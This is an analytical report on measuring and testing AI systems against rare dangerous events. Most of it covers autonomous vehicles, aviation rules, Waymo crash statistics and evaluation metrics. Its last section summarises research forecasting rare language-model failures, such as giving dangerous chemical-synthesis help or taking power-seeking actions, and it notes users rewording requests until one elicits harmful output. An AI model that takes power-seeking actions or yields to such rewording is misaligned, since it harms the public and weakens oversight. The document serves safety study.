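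In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on AI that assists people or works alongside them. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) reports that EASA expects developers to show that their data are complete and representative. Complete data cover the combinations of conditions in the operational design domain. Representative data follow the distribution that the developers have prescribed for the system's inputs. This wording leaves room for deliberate oversampling, because the prescribed distribution need not match ordinary flying. For a collision-avoidance system, for instance, developers could prescribe a distribution made up entirely of close encounters. The concept paper describes "anticipated" ways to comply and sets no numerical thresholds.

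Article 10 of the EU AI Act is the only legislation among these texts. It requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the system's purpose. It does not specify how many examples are needed or whether a rare danger should appear at its natural frequency. It also does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. Most high-risk systems originally had to comply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this date.

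### Measures of a match

Stefani and colleagues propose a way to put a number on representativeness. They sort the values of one condition, such as the distance between two aircraft, into bins and calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over bins of P × ln(P/Q)

P is the share of examples that should fall in a bin, and Q is the share that does. A perfect match scores zero. The proposed engineering guidance is to treat a score below 0.05 as excellent, one below 0.15 as good and one of 0.5 or more as a failure. If a bin is empty, Q is set to one in a million so that the formula gives a finite answer.

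This measure barely changes when a rare scenario is missing, because it weights every bin by how common the bin should be. If a scenario that should make up 0.01% of the data is missing and everything else matches perfectly, the score is about 0.0004, which counts as excellent. If the missing scenario should make up 1% of the data, the score is still only 0.08, which counts as good. But if hazards should make up one example in a million and the developers have raised them to half of the data, the score is 0.69, which counts as a failure. Stefani and colleagues therefore check for missing combinations separately. They do this after the frequencies match, because adding data to correct the frequencies also changes the mix of combinations.

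Another difficulty is that nobody knows the true frequencies exactly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine observed counts with a prior estimate and let the weight of that estimate vary. The result is a range for the distance between the dataset and real use:

distance = ½ × sum over categories of |share in the dataset − share in real use|

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have nothing in common. A wide range means the developers need more observations of real use.

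The worked example has 1,600 scenarios in 32 categories, each a combination of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. By design, it contains a disproportionate number of scenarios with difficult conditions such as bad weather and darkness. The distance was still only 0.0011 to 0.0045, which looks like an almost perfect match.

The match is probably an artefact. All three published distances are close to 0.37 × s/(s + 1,600), where s is the weight of the prior estimate, expressed as a number of observations. The distances would follow this formula if the dataset's 1,600 scenarios were also used as the observations of real driving. The calculation would then mostly compare the dataset with itself, and the distance between the dataset and the prior estimate would be about 0.37. The example shows how the method works, but it is not evidence that an oversampled dataset can match real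 driving.

### A minimum for each cell

Coverage needs a different kind of check, such as a minimum count for each combination of conditions, or cell. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes one for test scenarios:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of independent tests in a cell, ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured success rate, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. At 95% confidence, keeping the error within 10 percentage points requires 185 tests, and keeping it within one point requires 18,445.

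The proposal applies this guarantee to every cell at once, but the formula supports it for only one cell at a time. To cover 32 cells together, the developers would have to divide δ by 32, which raises the number of tests per cell from 185 to 358. The formula also applies to testing a model, not training it. A training set with 185 recordings of the same pedestrian at the same crossing would meet the count but teach a model little about pedestrians elsewhere.

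Minimum counts become impractical as the number of conditions grows. The earlier example, with ten conditions of five values each, would need 1.8 billion tests at 185 per cell. Developers therefore have to choose which cells to track. EASA's concept paper anticipates a check on pairs of conditions, and the example has only 1,125 pairs of values. Each scenario contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen scenarios could include every pair. Those scenarios could still leave out the dangerous combination of night, fog and a pedestrian behind a lorry, because including every pair doesn't guarantee including every combination of three.

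### Searching existing logs

The cheapest source of rare scenarios is often the recordings a company already has. Each time a self-driving car fails or a safety driver takes over, engineers usually work out what was unusual about the situation. They search the logs for similar scenes, label them, add some to the training data and keep others for testing. After retraining, they check that the model now handles the situation and has not become worse at anything else.

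Yildiz and colleagues, several of whom work at Nuro, describe how they searched for and labelled 90,000 scenes from the company's fleet, each 5 to 15 seconds long. Software cuts a scene out of the raw video when it detects signs of a potentially interesting event, such as sharp braking or a short distance to another vehicle. The team labelled the scenes using 68 conflict types from the SHRP 2 driving study's list, such as a vehicle turning across another's path.

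A mostly automated annotation system labelled 10,000 of the scenes. The researchers trained a model that interprets images and text on 8,000 of these and had it label the other 80,000. They then used its labels to train SCOUT, a much smaller model that reads the internal features the car's perception software has already computed.

| Labeller | Time per scene | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
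| Person | 10–15 minutes | – | – |
| Large image-and-text model | 69.4 seconds | 86% | 82% |
| SCOUT | 7.3 seconds | 82% | 79% |

At these speeds, labelling all 90,000 scenes would take one person at least 15,000 hours and SCOUT about 180. The extra machine-made labels also improved SCOUT's F1 score, which was 0.70 when it trained on 10,000 scenes and 0.80 when it trained on 80,000.

The precision and recall figures are averages over groups of conflict types, so they could hide poor results on the rarest types. They also measure agreement with the mostly automated annotator, which may have made mistakes. Suppose a conflict occurs in one scene in 10,000, and SCOUT finds 79% of cases with a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 90,000 scenes, it would find about seven of the nine real cases, along with about 900 false ones. People would still have to check about 900 scenes, instead of all 90,000.

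More fundamentally, SCOUT can find only the conflicts on its list. It might classify a mattress sliding off a roof rack as a rear-end conflict, or miss it entirely. Like the original SHRP 2 search, the initial cut also misses dangers that set off none of its signals. Developers can reduce both problems by also reviewing a random sample of the scenes that the search did not select, although a small sample will rarely contain a very rare event.

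Yildiz and colleagues measured how well SCOUT labels scenes. They did not retrain a driving model on the scenes it found, so their results do not show how much the full loop improves driving.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes, and they show how drivers avoided a crash, which crash records don't. A model needs both kinds of data. Suppose 1,000 drivers face the same emergency. Of the 900 who brake early, 9 crash, and of the 100 who brake late, 9 crash. In the crash records, half the drivers braked early and half braked late, so early braking appears to make no difference. Adding the 982 drivers who avoided a crash shows that early braking cut the risk from 9% to 1%.

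A recording of a crash can include good driving. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 144 crashes from about 1,000 surveillance videos and labelled the manoeuvres of the 385 road users involved. They judged 117 manoeuvres unsafe, 52 neutral and 234 safe because these made the situation less dangerous. Most of the safe manoeuvres were braking. If a developer labelled everything in these videos as dangerous, a model could learn that braking is a mistake.

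Li and colleagues also make a statistical case for near misses, based on Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. If the chance of a crash in one window is p, the information per window is

1 / (p(1 − p)), or about 1/p when p is small

With N independent windows, the typical error in the estimate of p, as a fraction of p, is then at least about

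1 / √(N × p)

If one in a million windows contains a crash, 100 million windows contain about 100 crashes, which gives an error of 10%. Li and colleagues also count near misses, which raises the event rate from p, the fraction of windows with a crash, to p + α, where α is the additional fraction with a near miss. With 99 near misses for every crash, the same 100 million windows contain about 10,000 events, and the error falls to 1%.

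But this is the error in the combined rate of crashes and near misses. To get the crash rate, the developers have to multiply by the share of these events that were crashes. They can estimate that share only from the same 100 crashes, so its error is still about 10%. Counting near misses therefore does not, by itself, make the crash rate more precise.

Near misses can help show what makes a crash more likely. If ice raises the rates of crashes and near misses by the same factor, that factor can be estimated about ten times more precisely from 10,000 events than from 100. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the two published counts for the SHRP 2 driving study give only about 1.7 and 3.6 near misses per crash. At those ratios, using both kinds of event would make such estimates about 1.7 to 2.2 times as precise as using crashes alone.

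The benefit of adding near misses to a dataset depends on their having the same causes as crashes, which is not always true. A driver who has fallen asleep does not brake or swerve at the last moment, so a search for sudden manoeuvres will find few near misses involving sleeping drivers. Parking produces many near misses but few deaths. A dataset dominated by near misses may therefore teach a model mostly about dangers that drivers are good at avoiding.

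There is no agreed definition of a near miss. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Li and colleagues report clear danger at very low values but no consensus on values between 1 and 2.5 seconds. Many situations below 1.5 seconds end safely.

One proposed method uses a model to select near misses, by taking every safe outcome to which the model gave a crash probability above some threshold. The selection then depends on what the model has already learned. If it has not learned that a loose load is dangerous, it will give scenes with loose loads a low crash probability, and they will be left out. Developers could add cases that people or other sensors have flagged, especially those to which the model gave a low crash probability.

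### Filtering in stages

Another approach is to remove the safe examples that are easiest to recognise, so that rare events make up a larger share of what remains. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) do this in stages and call it densifying the dataset. They tested it on two standard simulations, one of a lunar lander that must not crash and one of a two-legged walker that must not fall.

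In the first stage, a model learns to score events higher than safe moments, and the researchers discard everything below a threshold. In the second, a network with two branches trains on all the events and the remaining safe moments. One branch samples the two classes equally often, and the other samples examples in their natural proportions. In the third stage, the researchers adjust the last layers using only episodes that ended in an event, so the model compares the final moments with the safe ones that led up to them.

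The first stage removed 95% of the lander's safe examples and kept 99% of its events, which reduced the imbalance ratio from 12,600 to about 630. For the walker, it removed 79% of the safe examples and kept 88% of the events, and the ratio fell from 15,600 to about 3,700. After all three stages, the results were as follows, with the last two columns calculated at the original ratios:

| Task | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms per real event | Precision |
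|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 99.2% | 0.94% | 118 | 0.8% |
| Walker | 93.1% | 8.34% | 1,301 | 0.07% |

Bai and colleagues aimed for both high recall and high precision. Their method achieved high recall and outperformed class-balanced sampling and two-stage training, but its precision is still very low. A warning system that raised 118 false alarms for each correct one would be hard to use, although the output could be used to select scenes for human review.

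In the walker results, the reported AUC of 0.72 is also inconsistent with the recall of 93.1% and false-positive rate of 8.34%, which together imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same data. Perhaps the lower figure covers only the difficult examples left after filtering.

Filtering cannot add kinds of events that are missing from the data, and an event discarded in the first stage is lost if later stages don't process the discarded data. Developers also have to recalibrate the model's probabilities on unfiltered data, as with any selective undersampling.

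### Simulated and generated scenarios

Simulation can supply events that are absent from driving logs and too dangerous to stage. Many generators start from a recorded scene and change the path of one other vehicle so that it endangers the car being trained. The choice of path matters because few real drivers would follow one designed only to cause a collision.

Stoler and colleagues tried to make these threats more realistic. They trained a network to represent driving behaviour, first on ordinary recordings and then on the 144 crashes from surveillance video. Their method, RCG, generates 32 possible paths for the other vehicle and keeps the six that come closest to the car. It then picks the one that most resembles known unsafe driving. They added RCG to two existing generators, CAT and SEAL, and trained driving policies (the models that steer and control speed) in a simulator. Each policy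 started from the same 400 recorded scenes.

These results are averages over seven sets of test scenes. Two sets were unmodified recordings, and five contained threats made by the different generators.

| Training scenes | Success | Left the road | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes only | 36.1% | 24.9% | 39.0% |
| GOOSE | 31.2% | 30.9% | 37.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 34.7% | 28.5% |
| CAT with RCG | 40.4% | 31.0% | 28.6% |
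| SEAL | 39.8% | 28.9% | 31.3% |
| SEAL with RCG | 42.8% | 26.5% | 30.7% |

Training with generated threats can help. Compared with training on recorded scenes alone, SEAL with RCG raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points and reduced the crash rate by 8.3 points. But GOOSE, an older generator, lowered the success rate by about five points. CAT reduced the crash rate the most, by 10.5 points, but raised the rate of leaving the road by 9.8 points, so the policy seems to have exchanged one kind of failure for another.

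RCG itself had almost no effect on crashes. It raised the success rate mainly by keeping the car on the road, probably because more realistic threats require less violent swerves. In one test scene, the policy trained with SEAL alone overreacted to a merging vehicle and hit another car, while the policy trained with RCG avoided both. Without the real crashes, the success rate of SEAL with RCG fell from 42.8% to 38.4%.

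Results on the unmodified recordings are the best evidence that the benefit extends beyond generated threats. Compared with training on recorded scenes alone, SEAL with RCG raised the success rate from 49.8% to 55.5% on ordinary scenes and from 29.0% to 36.5% on difficult ones. The size of the gain is uncertain because these figures average four training runs, which typically differed from the average by three to five points. Even the best policy failed in nearly half of the ordinary scenes, and a commercial system that rarely fails in ordinary traffic might gain more or less from the same threats.

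A generator can produce thousands of scenes that are all alike in some important way. Every threat in this experiment came from one of 400 recorded scenes, so the roads and surrounding traffic were limited to those. Changing one vehicle's path cannot add a flooded road, just as SMOTE cannot create a new kind of hazard by interpolation. Li and colleagues warn that simulated drivers do not make the full range of human errors, even when developers randomly vary the drivers' behaviour. They also criticise judging a simulation by its total distance, which does not show that it included the dangerous combinations. The cell counts described above would be a better check.

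*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* cautions that more realistic images do not necessarily make a car drive more safely when its actions affect what happens next. For example, a generated video may show convincing rain on the windscreen while the tyres grip as if the road were dry. A driving policy trained on that video would learn to brake too late.

Yang and colleagues recommend publishing the gap between simulated and real results whenever a simulation informs decisions about real use:

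gap = |success rate in simulation − success rate in reality|

Developers should report the gap between simulated and real performance with its uncertainty, both overall and for the condition in which the system does worst. For example, if a policy succeeds in 95% of simulated emergency stops but only 80% of real ones on a wet test track, the gap is 15 percentage points, and the developers should look for the cause before generating more wet-road scenes. The most dangerous scenarios may have no real trials for comparison. Developers can then measure the gap only on milder versions, such as a dummy pedestrian at low speed, and have to assume that it does not grow much as the danger increases.

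## How can performance on rare events be measured?

Developers need accurate success rates for both simulated and real performance to report the gap between them. For rare events, the accuracy of each rate depends almost entirely on how many events the test contains, and a test made of ordinary operation contains very few.

### How many events a test needs

Suppose a test includes n real events and the model's true recall is R. The measured recall has a standard error of √(R(1 − R)/n), and about 95% of the time it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Setting that distance equal to a chosen margin d and solving for n gives

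n = 1.96² × R × (1 − R) / d²

Measuring a recall near 95% to within five percentage points takes about 73 events (3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05²). If the base rate is one in 10,000, developers have to draw about 730,000 random cases to find that many. Measuring a recall near 99% to within one point takes about 380 events, which requires about 3.8 million cases at the same base rate.

The formula is optimistic because it treats errors in both directions as equally likely. If a model detects 69 of 73 hazards, its measured recall is 94.5%, but an exact calculation gives a 95% range from 86.6% to 98.5%. If the true recall is at the bottom of that range, the model misses hazards more than twice as often as it did in the test. The developers also need about 73 events for each kind of hazard they want to report separately.

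The false-positive rate is much easier to measure. Among 730,000 random windows, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% raises about 7,300 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within a few per cent of its value.

### When nothing goes wrong

Sometimes a test produces no failures at all. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

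(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a detector that catches all 300 hazards in a test could still miss 1% of similar hazards.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a single death. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distance for two harder questions, and for injuries and crashes:

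| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

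A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. "Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that mileage estimates of this kind, from RAND and two companies, rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula, and it matters little for the billions of miles, which correspond to nearly 100 deaths. The problem is serious for much safer cars. If a fleet had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, the formula behind the last row would give only 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

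In an exact calculation, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.74 after one death and 6.30 after two. The fleet could therefore pass with one death in 435 million miles or two in 578 million. It would need to drive about 578 million miles to have an 80% chance of passing.

All these figures assume that the car and its surroundings don't change. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that this assumption is normally wrong but defends the calculation as a check on overoptimism, because a claim that fails under the best possible conditions will also fail under real ones. It adds that nobody builds a car without first taking precautions, so the more realistic question is how much the miles driven add to the confidence developers already had.

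### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's own analysis, they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes involving a serious injury or a death were 95% less common. The published percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about 3 of these more serious crashes and that human drivers would have had about 58.

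*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a similar 81% reduction in injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The institute's researchers decided for themselves which crashes a person would have reported to the police, and by that standard Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. But they used crash reports that the companies filed and mileage that Waymo supplied, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

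Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on its rate there is 3/67.1, or 0.045 per million miles. This is below the human rate of 0.15, which is good evidence of an improvement. Waymo also had none in Atlanta, but in only 8.6 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so this is weaker evidence.

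Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo does not report them separately because it has not driven far enough in its service areas for a statistically significant comparison. By a rough calculation from Kalra and Paddock's numbers, even 271.3 million miles with no deaths would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just over the human figure of 1.09. With one death, the bound would be 1.75.

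These bounds are only illustrative, since the national rate is a poor standard for Waymo. That rate includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in five urban areas with almost no snow. Waymo also counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than people killed.

The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely. Waymo adds that its cars don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk or distracted. It also reports that in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But deaths and injuries don't have identical causes, and a new kind of failure could be both very rare and often fatal. The reduction in injury crashes also varies by crash type, from 96% at intersections to 48% for rear-end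 crashes.

The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo defends this by arguing that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each comparison. The total therefore shows that the service as a whole has been safer than human driving on these streets, but it is much weaker evidence about the latest version or about a rare scenario such as a closed freeway.

### Two curves for one detector

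To compare models before deployment, a developer usually has each model score the examples in a labelled test set. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the decision threshold moves. The area under this curve, the AUC used in earlier sections, is the chance that the model scores a random event above a random non-event. A precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of alarms that are real, against recall.

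Take the million driving windows with 100 hazards again, and a detector with three possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Hazards caught | False alarms | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 10 | 0.001% | 83% |
| Medium | 80 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Low | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 0.98% |

The detector looks nearly perfect on a ROC plot, where all three points lie in the leftmost hundredth of the graph, but a precision-recall plot shows precision falling sharply once recall passes 50%.

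Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that the ROC plot is easy to misread in this way. As events become rarer, a detector's precision falls, but its point on the ROC plot doesn't move. A precision-recall plot shows the drop in precision. Its baseline falls too, because a model that guesses at random has a precision equal to the share of positives in the data.

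Many researchers have concluded that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better measure for choosing between models when classes are unbalanced. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They show that both areas can be written in terms of false positives:

ROC area = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false-positive rate / alarm rate)

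The averages use one threshold for each real event, set at that event's score, and the alarm rate is the share of all cases that trigger an alarm. Dividing by the alarm rate gives false positives more weight at high thresholds, where there are few alarms. In the example, the alarm rate is 60 in a million at the high threshold and 10,098 in a million at the low one, so the same false-positive rate gets about 168 times as much weight at the high threshold.

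Two variations on the original detector, A, show how this affects a comparison. Detector B raises 100 false alarms at the high threshold instead of 10. Detector C differs from A only in catching the hundredth hazard at the low threshold.

| Detector | False alarms at the high threshold | Hazards caught at the low threshold | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 99 | 0.9938 | 0.47 |
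| B | 100 | 99 | 0.9937 | 0.21 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 0.9987 | 0.47 |

The precision-recall area distinguishes A from B but not A from C, while the ROC area distinguishes A from C but not A from B. If a missed hazard does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the low threshold is the best of the three for every detector. At that threshold, A and B perform identically and C does less harm than either. A developer who chose by precision-recall area would have seen a large difference between A and B and missed C's advantage. But if a review team could check only 60 alarms per million windows, the high threshold would be the relevant one, and A would be clearly better than B.

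McDermott and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. They recommend the ROC area when missed events do serious harm or the consequences of errors are unknown, and the precision-recall area when false positives are the more serious error, as when a company chooses a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" also proves that choosing models by precision-recall area can favour groups in which events are more common. In a simulation with event rates of 5% and 1% in two groups, the researchers repeatedly tried 15 random changes to a model's ranking of cases and kept the best one. When they judged by ROC area, the ranking improved in both groups, but when they judged by precision-recall area, it got worse in the group with fewer events. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups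 had similar event rates. If hazards in a driving dataset were five times as common at night as by day, developers who used precision-recall area could tend to select models that were better at night.

The claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better metric for imbalanced data than the area under the ROC curve has spread partly by repetition. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that had not made it.

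Several later papers defend the ROC curve. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, used simulations and a real case to argue that critics had misinterpreted the difference between the ROC and precision-recall curves. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found that the ROC area barely changed with the share of positives, apart from small fluctuations when positives were extremely rare. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns against confusing class imbalance with the costs of errors, and notes that the precision-recall area has no clear interpretation. However, *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for unbalanced data, still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier in calling the precision-recall area more informative.

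A measure that ignores the base rate is useful for comparing models across datasets, but it doesn't show an operator how many alarms will be false. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that the operator needs precision for that. For a safety system with a known purpose, recall and the number of false alarms at the threshold the developers intend to use are more useful than the area under either the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve.

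### Weighting an enriched test set

Since random sampling finds so few events, developers often build an enriched test set, in which events are much more common than in use. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over to actual use, provided that the test events resemble real ones and the safe examples are a fair sample. Precision does not carry over, so the developers have to weight the results:

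weight of an example = its class's share of actual use / its class's share of the test set

Suppose a test set has 500 hazards and 10,000 safe windows, and the detector catches 475 of the hazards with 50 false alarms. Its precision on the test set is 475/525, or about 90%. If only one window in 10,000 is a hazard in actual use, each hazard in the test set gets a weight of 0.0021 and each safe window a weight of 1.05. The weighted total is then about 1.0 for true alarms and 52.5 for false ones, so precision in use would be about 1.9%.

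Enrichment can instead leave the developers with too few safe examples. If the detector had raised no false alarms on the 10,000 safe windows, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would still be 0.03% by the rule of three. At 95% recall, its precision in use could then be as low as 24%, even though it was 100% on the test set.

The same weighting applies to different kinds of hazard. Suppose 80% of real hazards involve another vehicle and 20% involve a pedestrian, but the test set has equal numbers of each. If recall is 98% for vehicles and 80% for pedestrians, overall recall is 89% on the test set and 94.4% in use. The developers should also report the 80% recall for pedestrians, because the weighted average hides it.

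Radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare, whereas a fixed model gives an image the same score however common cancer is in the test. A test enriched with cancer cases can therefore overestimate the share of cancers that radiologists working with AI will find in ordinary screening.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends this weighting from a fixed test set to scenarios that a simulator generates. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary use and f(x) be 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if not. The failure rate is

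failure rate = sum over x of p(x) × f(x)

Now let the tester draw scenarios with different probabilities q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible:

failure rate = sum over x of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

This is an average over scenarios drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it with n tests:

estimate = (1/n) × sum over the n tests of f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

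Suppose the car in front brakes violently in one scenario out of 1,000, the system crashes in 2% of those, and it never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 20 in a million. In 10,000 ordinary tests the expected number of crashes is 0.2, so the most likely result is none. If the tester makes the car in front brake violently in half the tests, about 100 of them end in a crash, and each crash is given a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/10,000, again 20 in a million, with a typical error of about 10%. Ordinary testing would need about 5 million tests to get the same error.

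The tester has to know where failures are likely, and a wrong guess is dangerous. Suppose low sun also causes crashes, and it occurs in 1% of real scenarios but only 0.01% of the tester's. Each low-sun test then has a weight of 100. In 10,000 tests, the tester will often see no low-sun crash and underestimate the crash rate. A single low-sun crash would add 100/10,000, or 1 percentage point, to the estimate, which is 500 times the crash rate from violent braking.

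DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a 2026 article from a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a way to limit the weights called a defensive mixture. Testers draw a share α of the tests from scenarios that look dangerous and the rest from ordinary operation. The probability q(x) of testing scenario x is then at least (1 − α) times its probability p(x) in ordinary operation, so no weight p(x)/q(x) can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 10 when α is 0.9.

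DNV and its collaborators find the dangerous scenarios by fitting a fast statistical model to the results so far and using it to pick new tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. After the weighted tests, they calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. In simulations of a car's cruise control and of a drone holding its height, this method gave less variable estimates and tighter bounds than ordinary sampling.

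### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling gets much harder when a scenario consists of many separate choices, because the weight of the whole scenario is the product of the weights of its parts. Suppose a nearby driver behaves aggressively with a probability of 10% at each moment, and the tester raises this to 50%. The weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for an aggressive moment and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a calm one. The average squared weight per moment is

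0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.64

Over ten moments it is 1.64¹⁰, or about 140, and over 50 moments it is about 55 billion. A few tests with huge weights then determine the estimate. Liu and Feng report that this variance makes importance sampling severely inefficient for complex driving scenarios, and that many existing methods can handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

Feng and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding actions that lead to a desired result. Here the model is the one from Liu and Feng's earlier example, which controls the traffic around the car under test. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from its training data and joined the critical ones together.

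The surrounding traffic drives naturally most of the time and behaves aggressively only at critical moments. A moment of natural driving has a weight of 1, so it adds nothing to the variance. In the example above, if the tester changed the driver's behaviour at only 3 of the 50 moments, the average squared weight would be 1.64³, or 4.4, instead of 55 billion.

Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on physical tracks, with simulated vehicles added to what it perceived. They reported that their method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. Dividing Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles by 100,000 to get 88,000 would be misleading, because the speed-up is for estimating a crash rate in simulated traffic, while the 8.8 billion miles refer to deaths on real roads.

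More tests do not correct errors in the simulator. If real drivers brake violently twice as often as simulated ones, the estimate of 20 crashes per million scenarios should be 40, and running a thousand times as many tests would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The same limit applies to the tens of billions of simulated miles that Waymo's automated critic reviews. DNV lists the accuracy of the simulator and the assumed operating conditions among the assumptions behind any upper bound. Importance sampling also depends on knowing p(x) for the most dangerous scenarios, for which developers have the least data.

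### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model may behave well in a test of a thousand requests but still fail when millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from the small test. Because a model's answers are partly random, each request has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability.

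Measuring each request's elicitation probability gives much more information than counting failures. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly produce a safe answer if a tester tries it once. But the tester can estimate the probability by asking many times or, if the unwanted output is a fixed piece of text, calculate it by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. The tester can then see how close each request came to causing a failure, much as near misses show how close drivers came to crashing.

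The forecast concerns the most dangerous requests, since they are the first to cause trouble. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of requests above a score) ≈ a × score + b

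The researchers fit this line to the highest scores in the test and extend it to requests rarer than any they tried.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line holds, it falls by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

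| Requests | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no failures. The rule of three would then put the average failure rate below 0.3%, but that average doesn't show whether any single request is dangerous. According to the forecast, the worst of a million requests will probably cause a failure about once in every 15 attempts, which matters if a user can find that request and repeat it.

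Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probabilities grew predictably with the number of requests. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power.

A factor of a thousand is still small compared with actual use. Even one request from each of ChatGPT's weekly users would be nearly a million times as many requests as in a test of 1,000. A small error in the slope of the line also produces a larger error in the forecast with every factor of ten. In the example, if −ln p fell by a quarter with each factor of ten instead of a third, the most dangerous of a million requests would have an elicitation probability of about 2% instead of 6.5%.

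The method also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of what people will ask. But a user trying to get dangerous instructions rewords requests until one works. A few determined users could therefore get those instructions with far fewer requests than the forecast implies.

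## What happens when the mix of situations changes after training?

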